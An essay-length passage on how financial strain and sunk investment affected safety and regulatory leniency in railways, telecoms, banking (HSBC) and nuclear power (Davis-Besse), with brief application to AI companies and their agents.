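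The new board dismissed a quarter of the drivers and firemen without warning and replaced men who protested with much less experienced ones. Early in 1843 a goods train ran into the back of a passenger train at Cudworth and killed a passenger. The goods driver had worked on locomotives for only three weeks. The Board of Trade, the government department that supervised railways, publicly blamed the directors, whose crews had been driving nearly 150 miles a day on 13 days out of 14. Its criticism eventually forced the company to hire experienced men and give crews more rest.

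This case includes every step of the causal chain for firms, from disappointing revenue to a death that better practice might have prevented. But the pressure came from investors who wanted income, and the directors who had overseen the spending resisted it. This suggests the cause was a shortage of cash for dividends, not managers justifying their own past decisions. Officials also responded to the struggling company by demanding more care, the opposite of what the claim about governments predicts.

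A second case is less clear. In 1848 experienced drivers left the London and North Western Railway in a dispute. According to Turnip Rail (2012), they feared a wage cut. The company hired replacements, including men trained at the government's works at Woolwich, and two accidents followed. Ministers had refused to intervene when the drivers warned of danger. *Dangers of the North-West Passage at Home*, an angry article in the Spectator that August, accused the government of helping the company but conceded that the accidents might be a coincidence.

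Two incidents are too few to show whether poor railways were generally more dangerous than rich ones. Henry Labouchere, the minister responsible for railways, told MPs in 1848 that accidents had greatly diminished, partly thanks to his inspectors' suggestions. He was defending his department's budget at the time, according to *The Railway Commission* in Hansard, the official record of debates in Parliament.

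### Oversight before and after the crash

Parliament created railway inspectors in 1840 and in 1842 gave the government power to postpone the opening of an unsafe line, according to *175 years making Britain's railways safer*, a history by today's regulator, ORR. Parliament kept both measures through the railway mania but gave up control over which lines to build. A Railway Board had examined proposals in 1844 and tried to fit them into a national plan. Parliament ignored more than a third of its recommendations, and the Board closed in July 1845. That autumn promoters were preparing an estimated 1,263 new railways for the next parliamentary session. The Board closed two years before spending peaked, so fear of losing money already spent cannot explain its closure.

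After share prices fell, Parliament tried again by setting up a separate Railway Commission in 1846. The government drafted a bill to give it wider powers but withdrew it in 1847. George Bankes, an MP who wanted to abolish the Commission, said that landowners and the railway interest had both opposed the bill. His motion to abolish the Commission in 1848 failed by 62 votes to 73. Bankes said he wanted to save money, since the Commission cost about three times as much as the office it had replaced. Hudson voted with him, and another MP said that the railway directors in the chamber would be glad to be rid of all supervision. William Gladstone, who had promoted the railway law of 1844, also voted for abolition, complaining that the Commissioners had too little work. The *Railway Regulation Act, 1851* abolished the Commission and returned its powers to the Board of Trade (Irish Statute Book).

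This is some evidence for the claim about governments, because a regulator shrank after a crash and the industry's best-known figure wanted it abolished. But no speaker in the 1848 debate argued that supervision would endanger investors' money, and inspection of new lines continued. The state also had trouble keeping its inspectors. The prime minister, Lord John Russell, told MPs that one of the ablest, Captain Codrington, had left for a railway company because it offered more than three times his public salary.

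### The dispute over brakes

On most early trains, the driver braked the engine while guards worked separate brakes further back, and they seldom acted at the same moment. A continuous brake works on every vehicle at once, and an automatic one also applies itself if the train breaks apart. In tests for a Royal Commission on railway accidents in the 1870s, express trains travelling at 45 to 48 miles an hour needed 800 to 1,200 yards to stop, which surprised the railway officials.

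The Board of Trade had been urging companies to fit stronger brakes since 1858. In 1879 the MP William Baxter told the Commons that inspectors had investigated 1,234 accidents between 1870 and 1876, and that good brakes might have prevented or softened 952 of them. Inspectors could only advise, because the *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* (Irish Statute Book) denied them "any powers of interference in the affairs of any company". By the time of Baxter's speech, companies had fitted continuous brakes to about 800 of nearly 4,000 engines and 8,000 of more than 30,000 carriages, and many of these brakes did not meet the Board's conditions.

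Cost was one reason for the delay. Colonel Makins, an MP and railway director, said that equipping his company's trains would cost £75,000 to £80,000, plus up to £6,000 a year in maintenance. According to Hansard, another MP put the price at £100 for an engine and £35 for a carriage. At those prices, equipping the whole British fleet would have cost about £1.45 million, roughly 3% of what investors had put into railways in 1847 alone. The industry could have afforded that over a few years, so the burden of its past investment explains little of a delay that lasted decades.

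Directors gave other reasons, saying that no brake was yet perfect, that a compulsory standard would let patent holders double their prices, and that companies needed time to compare rival designs. Baxter thought their engineers were attached to their own inventions. The London and North Western had fitted 600 brakes that broke the Board's conditions and would have had to replace them, a small sunk cost that may have made its chairman more stubborn. Race pressure explains the resistance poorly, because a company that held back only for fear of rivals should have welcomed a rule binding every line, and most of the directors who spoke opposed one. George Leeman, chairman of the North Eastern Railway, was an exception who backed the principle of continuous brakes.

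Another obstacle was the belief that companies should govern themselves. Viscount Bury told the House of Lords in 1877 that if officials dictated the details of railway working, responsibility for accidents would be divided and travel would become more dangerous. He pointed out that train accidents had killed 155 passengers between 1872 and 1875, about one for every 12 million journeys. According to Hansard, he also said the sums invested were so enormous that nobody would consider state control. He was referring to a government takeover of the railways, which he thought compulsory safety rules would lead to. The government also preferred persuasion, and began by asking the companies what they would do voluntarily.

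In June 1889 a crowded excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh, in Ireland. The crew divided the train, and the rear carriages rolled back into the train behind. The collision killed 78 people and injured 260. According to Hansard, a minister read the official report to the Commons that August. It concluded that an automatic brake would in all probability have prevented the collision. Twelve years after the Board set its conditions, 18% of English rolling stock still had no continuous brake, and another 22% had one that did not meet the conditions.

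The government's first bill met what the minister called "very large and persistent opposition". But within three months of the accident, Parliament passed a law that let the Board of Trade order companies to fit automatic continuous brakes on passenger trains, keep trains apart with the block system, and link points and signals so that they could not conflict. By then, far more money was invested in railways than in 1845. Sunk capital and a strong lobby may have helped to delay the law, but they did not prevent it once a disaster had made the danger obvious.

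Railway workers waited longer than passengers for protection. The Board of Trade's *Report upon the Accidents which have occurred on Railways* for 1856 counted 27 passengers and 142 workers killed. In 1899, ten years after Armagh, railway work killed 582 employees and injured 15,584. Esbester (2006), in *No Good Reason for the Government to Interfere*, notes that courts had denied injured workers compensation, which removed the companies' financial reason to protect them. Parliament did not let the Board make general rules for their safety until 1900. Oversight tightened until 1914, even though by 1900 the state had capped fares, costs were rising and profits were falling. If financial strain made governments lenient, oversight should have loosened. Esbester attributes the tightening to trade unions, growing public concern, and a Parliament with fewer railway directors and more labour members.

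### American railways after 1873

American companies built their lines far more cheaply than British ones did. The economic historian Mark Aldrich argues in *Death Rode the Rails* (2006) that light, single tracks, wooden bridges and few signals suited a country with thin traffic and little capital, but killed more people than British methods did. Companies had spent so little on each mile that the lines were dangerous before any financial crash put pressure on the companies.

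Richard White, in *Railroaded* (2011), argues that promoters built the lines across the American West well ahead of demand, with borrowed money and public subsidies, and that insiders often grew rich while the railways failed. Jay Cooke's bank had been selling bonds for one of these lines, the Northern Pacific, when it collapsed in September 1873. The panic that followed bankrupted about a quarter of the country's railways.

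Brakes on American passenger trains improved even though the railway industry had just gone through mass bankruptcy. By 1879 about three-quarters of American passenger vehicles had continuous brakes, Baxter told the Commons, compared with about a quarter of British ones. No federal law required them. American railways needed them more because most of their track had no fences, and crews refused to work trains without them. He said Americans also expected the brakes to pay for themselves within two or three years by preventing accidents. American railways were ahead of the more solvent British ones in adopting this costly safety device because owners gained from it and workers insisted on it.

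On freight trains, however, brakemen walked along the roofs to turn brakes by hand and stood between cars to join them. In the year to June 1893, coupling and uncoupling cars killed 433 workers and injured 11,277, according to the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Cars passed from one company's line to another's, so a new coupler was of limited use until other companies adopted a compatible one. This coordination problem would have existed even without debt. The federal government was also in no position to solve it after the 1873 panic, because the Commission did not exist until 1887.

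In March 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which required automatic couplers and power brakes on trains by the start of 1898. A new panic struck two months later and bankrupted many more companies. The railways pleaded financial hardship, and the Commission gave them until August 1900. This 31-month delay is the clearest case in the railway record of money trouble weakening oversight, but the rule survived. By 1902 coupling accidents were killing fewer than 200 workers a year and injuring fewer than 3,000, although railways employed many more people than in 1893.

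### Telecoms, the fibre glut and fraud

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened US local telephone markets to competition and required the established companies to lease parts of their networks to newcomers. Investment in communications equipment rose from $62 billion in 1996 to more than $135 billion in 2000, according to *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a comparison of the telecoms and AI booms. Companies borrowed much of the money. Telecoms companies issued about 15% of high-yield bonds, the riskier kind, in 1997 and nearly half by 2000.

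The builders relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, which would have meant growth of about 2,000-fold in three years. Odlyzko's measurements showed it roughly doubling every year, or growing eightfold in three years. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) cites estimates that 85% to 95% of the fibre laid in the United States was unused at the peak. Prices for long-distance capacity fell by as much as 90%.

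The damage from corner-cutting fell mainly on investors. WorldCom, a long-distance and internet company, had signed long leases for capacity on other companies' networks and had to keep paying when traffic was lower than expected. *Report of Investigation* (2003), written for the company's board by Dennis Beresford, Nicholas Katzenbach and C. B. Rogers, describes how managers recorded these payments as investments, which reduce profit gradually over several years, instead of as ordinary costs, which reduce it at once. Managers hid $3.8 billion of costs this way, and the company eventually overstated its assets by more than $11 billion. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 with $41 billion of debt.

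Global Crossing, which had laid undersea cables, swapped capacity with other carriers, sometimes for nearly equal sums. It counted what it received in the headline figures it gave investors but treated what it paid as an investment, so two companies could each seem to grow when little net money changed hands. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. In 2005 three of its executives paid $100,000 each to settle charges that they had not told investors how much the company depended on these swaps.

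WorldCom is strong evidence that committed spending can push managers into misconduct, because its managers concealed payments the company owed under contract. They deceived shareholders and lenders about revenue and costs, but there is much less evidence that they sold customers an untested or dangerous service. Customers suffered mainly when a provider ran out of money. For example, NorthPoint, a bankrupt broadband company, switched off about 100,000 lines in 2001.

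### How American officials answered the telecoms crash

In July 2002 Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told a Senate committee that the telecoms industry had lost about 500,000 jobs and $2 trillion of market value. He promised to keep telephone and internet services running and to help root out fraud, but also to allow prudent mergers and ease rules that discouraged investment. The same month he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he might let one of the regional telephone companies buy WorldCom, a deal that regulators would have been expected to refuse before the crash.

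Oversight of company accounts tightened at once when Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, also in July 2002. The act made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and set up a new board to supervise auditors. A court later sentenced WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, to 25 years in prison. The company itself was treated more leniently. In 2003 it settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for $750 million, a third of the original figure, and the judge accepted that a much larger penalty could have closed the company and cost thousands of innocent employees their jobs.

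In 2003 the FCC eased the network-sharing duties under the 1996 Act. Established telephone companies no longer had to lease rivals the new fibre they ran to homes, and the commission phased out a rule that let rivals offer broadband over the established companies' copper lines. It argued that companies would not build new networks if they had to share them. The timing fits the claim that governments loosen rules after a crash to revive investment, but a federal court had already struck down earlier sharing rules in May 2002, two months before WorldCom's bankruptcy, and Powell had favoured lighter regulation before the crash. The change mostly helped the old regional companies, which had survived, and hurt newcomers that had borrowed heavily to compete with them. To protect sunk investment, the FCC would have had to help the newcomers instead. The rules also did not concern safety, so we can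 infer little from their easing about whether officials would relax a test meant to prevent physical or financial harm.

### Limits of the comparison

Track and fibre last for decades. A railway company could wait for towns to grow, and fibre left unused in 2001 later carried the traffic its builders had hoped for, usually for new owners who had bought it cheaply. *The Capex Cycle* notes that chipmakers release leading AI chips about every two years, and that the rental price of an older chip has fallen by an estimated 70% since 2023. An AI company therefore has less time to earn back its money and may face stronger investment pressure than any railway did. That pressure may also pass sooner, because a company has less to defend once it has written off its chips, whereas railway directors sat in Parliament for half a century defending the same lines.

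Goswami compares the indebted telecoms companies that failed with OpenAI and Anthropic, but not with Microsoft or Alphabet. Evidence from WorldCom is therefore more relevant to the AI laboratories than to the largest builders of data centres.

The railway dispute also concerned improvements to trains already in service, whereas the claim about AI agents is that new products are released too early. A railway company needed years to refit thousands of carriages. An AI developer can correct an agent for all its users in a day, so an early release is easier to fix, but a faulty update can reach them all just as quickly.

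Railway inspectors in the 1870s knew where to look and whom to blame after a train collision, because it happened on the railway's own line and hurt its own passengers and staff. An AI agent can delete a customer's records or send money to the wrong account in another country, and the model's developer, the seller of the service and the owner of the data centre may all be different firms. Parliament acted within three months of the Armagh collision because it killed 78 people at once. If agents do their damage in many small, scattered failures, legal protection may come slowly, as it did for railway workers, who mostly died one or two at a time and had no such law until 1900.

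## How regulators treated banks and nuclear plants they could not easily close

Victorian officials could demand better brakes without stopping the trains. Regulators have a harder choice when the country would struggle to do without the company they regulate. A large bank holds other banks' money, and a nuclear plant may supply much of a region's electricity. Officials who regulate them can have the power to act and good evidence of danger, and still hesitate because acting could harm the economy. If the claim about governments is right, officials would hesitate over AI for the same reason.

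### Why dependence might make officials lenient

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business holds a "privileged position" in a market economy. Companies decide where to build and whom to hire. Voters blame the government when jobs disappear, but the government cannot order companies to invest, so officials have to give them reasons to. In *The Market as Prison* (1982), he explained that companies need not threaten anyone. If a new rule makes investment less attractive, each company invests a little less for its own reasons, unemployment rises, and officials learn to avoid such rules.

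Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies the idea to Tesla's car factory in the German state of Brandenburg. Tesla built most of the factory under provisional permits before the state granted the final environmental permit in March 2022. By then, refusing the permit would have meant telling Tesla to tear down a nearly finished building.

Critics answered that executives rarely agree, since a rule that burdens one company often helps its competitor. David Vogel, in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), also pointed out that Congress passed many environmental and safety laws in the late 1960s and early 1970s over the objections of business. He argued that companies lose influence when the economy is strong, because voters take growth for granted, and regain it when voters start to worry. If he is right, we should expect officials to be more lenient towards AI companies when growth looks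 fragile than during a boom.

In the 1970s, the Hungarian economist János Kornai described a related problem he called the soft budget constraint. Large state-owned firms in socialist Hungary could keep spending more than they earned without closing, because the government covered their losses with subsidies, tax relief, cheap loans or higher prices. Their managers came to expect this, so they took little care over costs and kept asking for new investment.

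A government could solve the problem by refusing to pay, but Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995 why such a threat is hard to believe. As an invented example, suppose a state bank lends $1 billion to a project without knowing whether it is good or bad. A good project repays the loan after a year. A bad one needs another $1 billion and then repays only $1.5 billion. The bank would not knowingly fund a bad project, since it costs $2 billion and returns $1.5 billion. But once the first billion is spent, the bank can either spend another $1 billion to get $1.5 billion or get nothing, so it pays. Firms foresee this and propose bad projects, taking advantage of a bank that correctly ignores its sunk costs.

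"Too big to fail" became a familiar phrase in 1984, when American regulators rescued the bank Continental Illinois and one regulator told Congress they would not let the eleven largest banks collapse. A bank's failure can bring down the banks that have lent to it, so the government may step in to protect everyone else. Jensen and Meckling expected lenders to restrain a risky company by charging it more, but lenders who expect a rescue have less reason to. If lenders think a bank has a 2% chance of failing each year, and that they would lose half their money if it did, they need an extra 1% in interest to cover the risk. If they believe the government would repay them in four failures out of five, they need only 0.2%. On $500 billion of debt, the bank saves $4 billion a year, and it pays less for taking further risks.

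Expecting a rescue from financial losses would make an AI company careless about its debts, but not about its agents unless managers also expected officials to overlook the harm those agents did.

### Why sunk money might weaken a company

Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, made nearly the opposite prediction in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a study of multinational companies. Before a company digs a mine, it can take its money to another country, so the government offers low taxes and few restrictions. Once the mine is working, the company cannot move it, and the government can demand more. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Chile, for example, raised taxes on American copper companies, then acquired majority shares in their mines, and finally nationalised the mines in 1971.

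The Long Island Lighting Company spent about $6 billion on its Shoreham nuclear plant in New York. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, federal regulators required workable evacuation plans. The county and the state refused to take part in one for Shoreham, and in 1989 the company agreed to hand over the finished plant to the state for one dollar. The plant never ran commercially. This was contrary to the prediction of the nuclear executive quoted by Arkes and Blumer, who had expected that nobody would stop a plant once enough steel and concrete was in the ground. However, officials spared the company much of the loss by letting it charge customers for the plant through their electricity bills.

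Lindblom and Vernon disagree less than they seem to, because Lindblom describes officials who worry about investment that companies have yet to make, and Vernon describes officials who already have the investment they wanted. Van Nieuwerburgh's projection of AI spending runs to 2032, and most of that spending is still to come, so AI companies can still threaten to build elsewhere. By Vernon's reasoning, their bargaining power should shrink as they finish building, unless governments want them to replace the chips every few years.

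### HSBC and the fear of a conviction

In December 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted breaking American money-laundering and sanctions laws. At least $881 million in drug money had passed through its American bank, including proceeds of Mexico's Sinaloa cartel. The American bank had put Mexico in its lowest risk category and failed to monitor $670 billion in transfers from HSBC's Mexican business. HSBC staff had also removed the names of Iranian and other customers from payment messages so that American banks' filters would not catch them.

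HSBC paid $1.92 billion and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the Justice Department would drop the charges if the bank complied with its terms for five years. The department prosecuted neither the bank nor any employee. According to an estimate quoted at the time, the payment equalled about five weeks of the bank's income.

*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, uses internal Treasury emails to reconstruct how this happened. By early September 2012 the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended seeking a guilty plea. On 10 September George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, warning that prosecuting such an important bank could spread financial trouble, particularly in Europe and Asia. On a call among the agencies the next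 day, American bank regulators said a guilty plea would oblige them to consider revoking HSBC's licence to operate in the United States. British regulators said even the threat of this could cause a global financial disaster. The prosecutors replied that their leaders were still strongly considering a prosecution but wanted to understand its consequences. On 7 November the attorney general, Eric Holder, joined a meeting at which the department offered the bank's executives the agreement.

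The staff concluded that Holder and other leaders had overruled their own specialists because they feared for the financial system. The emails make that likely but don't prove it. Prosecutors stopped joining the weekly calls after 11 September, so Treasury officials did not see the deliberations, and the Justice Department gave the committee no records of its own. The staff also worked for the party opposed to the administration, although Gulf News' *Some banks are too big even for US Justice Department* notes that no committee member formally dissented from the report.

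Holder himself gave some of the best evidence in March 2013, when he told senators that some institutions had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them" if a charge might damage the national or even the world economy. American Banker's *How Holder's Surprising "Too Big to Jail" Admission Changes Debate* reported that Mark Calabria, a critic of the administration's banking policy, called this "pretty much an admission" that the 2010 financial reforms had not ended too big to fail. Ten weeks later Holder told the House that people had misconstrued his remark. "Banks are not too big to jail," he said, and he promised to bring any case that prosecutors could prove (Breslow, 2013, *Eric Holder Backtracks Remarks on "Too Big To Jail"*). His first statement is stronger evidence because it was against his interest and agrees with the emails.

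Prosecutors had reason to worry that charging HSBC would harm innocent people. A criminal charge in 2002 helped destroy the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which employed 85,000 people worldwide, and the Supreme Court later overturned the firm's conviction. But the fear about HSBC rested on little analysis. David Cohen, a senior Treasury official, told senators that the Justice Department had asked how a criminal case would affect the financial system, and that the Treasury could not offer a meaningful assessment.

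Later cases suggest that prosecutors overestimated the danger of convicting a large bank or had not yet found a way around it. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas, two large European banks, pleaded guilty to crimes in 2014, and JPMorgan Chase and a subsidiary of Citigroup did so in 2015. Regulators let all four keep their licences, and none collapsed because of its plea. A conviction endangers a bank mainly through how regulators respond, and they can agree on that response with prosecutors beforehand.

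### Stricter capital rules for the same banks

Regulators were much less timid about how the largest banks financed themselves. A bank's capital is, roughly, its owners' money, which absorbs losses before its lenders lose anything. Before the crisis, international rules let a bank hold as little as $2 of common shareholders' money for every $100 of assets, adjusted for their riskiness. The Basel III agreement of 2010 raised this to $7, including a buffer, and regulators then required extra capital from the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

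In November 2012, the month Holder offered HSBC its agreement, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, named HSBC among four banks facing the highest surcharge then in use, another $2.50 of capital. A bank with $9.50 of capital can survive a $3 loss that would bankrupt a bank with $2. HSBC's size therefore brought it gentler treatment from prosecutors but harsher treatment from regulators. The capital rule was easier to impose because it was phased in from 2016 and a bank could meet it by keeping some of its profits. It could not close the bank overnight, as prosecutors feared a conviction might.

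In 2009, the Federal Reserve began testing whether the largest banks in the United States would survive a deep recession. The first stress tests covered 19 banks, and the Federal Reserve told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. Congress made such tests a yearly requirement in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010. In 2014, officials used them to reject plans by Citigroup and HSBC's American business to pay out money to shareholders.

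Bank regulators became strict after a period of leniency and a financial crisis. The commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis concluded in 2011 that regulators had often chosen not to use their power to protect the financial system. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), which argues that Congress should refuse AI companies a similar rescue, reports that in 2008 the government had to provide trillions of dollars in loans, guarantees and purchases through more than 20 programmes. The cost of the rescue gave officials a reason to demand more capital from the banks, even though the government still depended on them.

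In 2018 Congress loosened the rules for large banks, raising the size at which the toughest standards automatically applied from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $200 billion, failed in March 2023, and the government protected all its depositors, including those above the legal insurance limit. In its review, the Federal Reserve partly blamed the lighter supervision that had followed the 2018 law.

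### Davis-Besse and the December deadline

The most detailed record of a regulator weighing danger against a company's finances comes from the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The top of its reactor is closed by the vessel head, a steel cap about six inches thick. Nozzles pass through the head to hold the rods that control the nuclear reaction. The cooling water inside is under great pressure and contains boric acid. Because the acid can eat through ordinary steel, the head has a thin lining of stainless steel.

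In early 2001 inspectors found cracks around nozzles in reactor lids at the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina. If a crack went all the way round, pressure could force the nozzle out, and the reactor would lose cooling water through the hole. That August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, asked the owners of the 12 reactors most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Inspecting the nozzles required shutting down the reactor. By November the owners of ten reactors had complied or agreed to comply, and the NRC gave an eleventh 19 extra days.

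FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to delay shutting down the plant until it was due to refuel at the end of March 2002. According to *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*, a report by the NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell (2002), the company told officials that an earlier shutdown would mean paying for two within a few months, that Ohio might need the electricity in winter, that inspection equipment was scarce, and that workers would receive extra radiation. Owners had once passed the cost of a shutdown on to customers, but shareholders bore more of it after states began to open electricity supply to competition in the 1990s.

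The NRC's staff were unconvinced at first. All six other reactors of the same make had turned out to have cracks. On 16 November the director of its reactor office sent his superior a draft order to close Davis-Besse by the end of the year, writing that it was "unacceptable" for a plant to run any longer without an inspection. The agency's lawyers had no objection, but the commissioners' assistants asked why the reactor would be safe on 31 December and unsafe on 5 January. The staff had no good answer, because they had chosen the date for convenience.

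On 27 November an NRC manager telephoned FirstEnergy's president, told him about the draft order and asked what the company could do to make it unnecessary. The company offered to shut down on 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then, and assign an extra operator to respond to an accident. The next day NRC staff met and voted on whether to accept the offer. Three of them wanted to issue the order. The manager in charge then asked the narrower question of whether a nozzle was likely to fail before 16 February. Everyone agreed that it was not, and the director let the plant run.

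The second vote changed what the staff had to be sure of. The law allowed the NRC to close a reactor whenever it lacked reasonable assurance that the reactor was safe. Bell found that many staff instead wanted absolute proof that something was wrong, which they could not get while the reactor was running. Some also feared losing in court. FirstEnergy's president told Bell that a telephone call would have been enough for him to close the plant voluntarily, and the NRC's director confirmed that the company had said so. The NRC may have given way partly because it had little practice. In its first 28 years it had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once, in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep on duty.

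### The hole in the reactor head

After the shutdown, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the vessel head and found a cavity the size of a pineapple. Leaking water had dissolved the steel through to the lining, which was less than a third of an inch thick and never meant to hold the pressure. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the lining had bulged and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst and the emergency cooling had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head gave way.

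Bell concluded that letting Davis-Besse run past December was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on its owner. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, replied for all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (2003), calling most of the findings unjustified. He wrote that the NRC had always allowed owners to argue for a later date, and that its experts had agreed the delay posed no significant safety concern. He added that the inspection had proved them right about the cracks, and that nobody had known about the corrosion. He accepted only that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they understood the company's promises. Bell's office repeated its conclusion in its *Semiannual Report to the U.S. Congress* (2003).

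Meserve had a point about hindsight. The one crack running around a nozzle was 1.2 inches long and had not gone through the wall, so the accident the staff had considered was not imminent. But the staff had estimated the risk of only one kind of failure, and a plant can fail in ways nobody has thought of. GAO's consultants also found serious faults in the estimate and thought it too low, though it already exceeded the risk the NRC normally accepted. The NRC took a year to send the company a written explanation of its decision, and GAO's auditors said the record was too thin for them to judge whether the decision had been reasonable.

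Bell's conclusion about money is well supported but may be too strong. Agency staff told him they had considered the cost to FirstEnergy, and one of the agency's official goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on owners. One engineer thought it senseless to close the plant in December if it would then wait six weeks for inspection equipment. That was an argument about cost, because the accident that worried the staff could not have happened in a cold, unpressurised reactor. But the staff voted on a question of safety, and Bell found no document showing that anyone had knowingly accepted a danger to save the company money. Concern for the company's finances more likely affected how much doubt the staff would tolerate.

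That concern explains only a small part of the failure. The NRC's resident inspectors had seen boric acid on the reactor head and in the plant's air monitors but had not understood what it meant, and the agency inspected Davis-Besse less because it rated FirstEnergy a good performer. The NRC's investigators thought that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years, so an inspection in December would probably have found most of the cavity already there. FirstEnergy later commissioned another analysis for a dispute with its insurer. According to the NRC, which learned of it in 2007, that analysis concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks. If so, the six extra weeks of running could have done much of the damage, but FirstEnergy had a financial interest in the conclusion.

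FirstEnergy wanted to avoid losing revenue during a December shutdown and paying to arrange a second one. The costs that influenced its decision were therefore also not sunk, unlike the cost of the plant, which it would have paid whether or not the plant closed. They were costs of idle capacity, like those an AI company faces when it has chips it cannot otherwise use.

### What the regulator changed

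Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. The company replaced the vessel head and the plant's management. The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, the largest fine in the agency's history, and the company paid another $28 million to settle with the Justice Department. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, a task force made 51 recommendations, and the agency tightened its requirements for inspecting reactor heads, trained its inspectors to recognise corrosion and kept Davis-Besse under extra inspection until 2009. Many other plants replaced their heads with more corrosion-resistant ones.

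The NRC was less willing to change how it decided whether to close a plant. GAO recommended specific guidance for such decisions because, in the Davis-Besse case, NRC staff had used rules written for licence changes. The NRC said its guidance was sufficient. It also rejected a proposal to look for early signs that safety at a plant was getting worse, arguing that this would amount to managing the plant. The reforms therefore made another corroded reactor head unlikely, but did less to change how the NRC would handle another company's request for more time.

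### How far the pattern holds

The bank rules and the reactor inspections were lenient before a disaster or near miss and strict after it, as the regulation of British railway brakes was. Three Mile Island also fits this pattern. After the accident, the NRC stopped granting new operating licences for about a year and required expensive changes at existing plants, even though their owners had already sunk billions of dollars into them.

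HSBC does not fit, because prosecutors were lenient four years after the financial crisis, while bank regulators were becoming stricter. The kind of decision officials faced explains that case better. They imposed demanding rules when these applied to many companies and gave them time to adjust, but hesitated when one decision might immediately close a particular company. The NRC did the same when it asked the operators of 12 reactors to inspect them within five months, then hesitated over an order against the last one.

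Two industries are weak evidence for a general rule. People investigate leniency mostly when something has gone wrong, so there is no count of the extensions that did no harm or the dangers that early strictness prevented. The NRC acted on the cracks before anyone was hurt, and most owners obeyed. Banks and reactors also had specialist regulators with legal powers and staff who knew the industry, and a serious failure in either would have been hard to overlook. Neither case involved the release of a new product or showed officials being lenient merely because a company had already spent a great deal.

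For AI, whether regulators would close a company or only restrict one of its activities may matter more than the company's size, because officials should be much less afraid to order one agent withdrawn than they were to revoke HSBC's licence.

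## Financial strain and safety in other industries

Unlike the histories of Davis-Besse and HSBC, a statistical study of a whole industry includes firms that ran short of money and harmed nobody, so it can show whether strained firms do more harm on average. It is harder to show that the strain caused the harm, because bad management may cause both financial losses and injuries to workers, and an expensive accident can leave a sound company short of cash.

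### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its previous year's operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax). Using the earlier year's margin kept losses caused by an accident from being mistaken for its cause. She also adjusted for flight length, foreign airports, Alaskan weather and the general improvement in safety over the period.

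A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate is imprecise because accidents are rare, since each airline averaged only 1.3 a year and a fatal one about every six years. The effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. This is evidence against good management being the cause of both profits and safety, unless its quality changed from year to year along with profits.

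The link was strongest among the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect among the largest. She suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that federal inspectors may leave them less room to economise. She also studied incidents, hazards that stop short of an accident and are far more common. Among small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. Among large airlines, higher profits were associated with more reports. Rose warns against reading too much into this, because a careful airline may report more of its incidents than a careless one.

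Phillips and Sertsios (2011), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, found that airlines in financial distress mishandled more baggage and had more late flights, but that service improved again once they entered bankruptcy. A likely reason is that an American bankruptcy court can hold off creditors while a company reorganises, which relieves the shortage of cash. Distressed airlines also priced more aggressively, which Phillips and Sertsios interpret as an attempt to win customers and revenue quickly. That supports the claim that strained firms chase early revenue, although these airlines did so by changing fares, not by launching untested products. Mishandled baggage is also a weak guide to safety, because an airline could spend less on baggage handlers while protecting its maintenance budget, which federal rules partly dictate.

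### Debt and injuries at work

The largest of these studies, Cohn and Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), matched government injury records for 25,380 American workplaces of many kinds to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets (again one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year, and 6.5% more injuries serious enough that someone missed a day's work. Earlier studies had estimated that a safety inspection ending in a fine has a smaller effect on injuries.

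Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself in other years, so a permanently dangerous trade or a permanently poor manager could not explain the link between debt and injuries. Debt predicted injuries for the next two years, but injuries did not predict later debt, as they should have if injuries were causing the debt.

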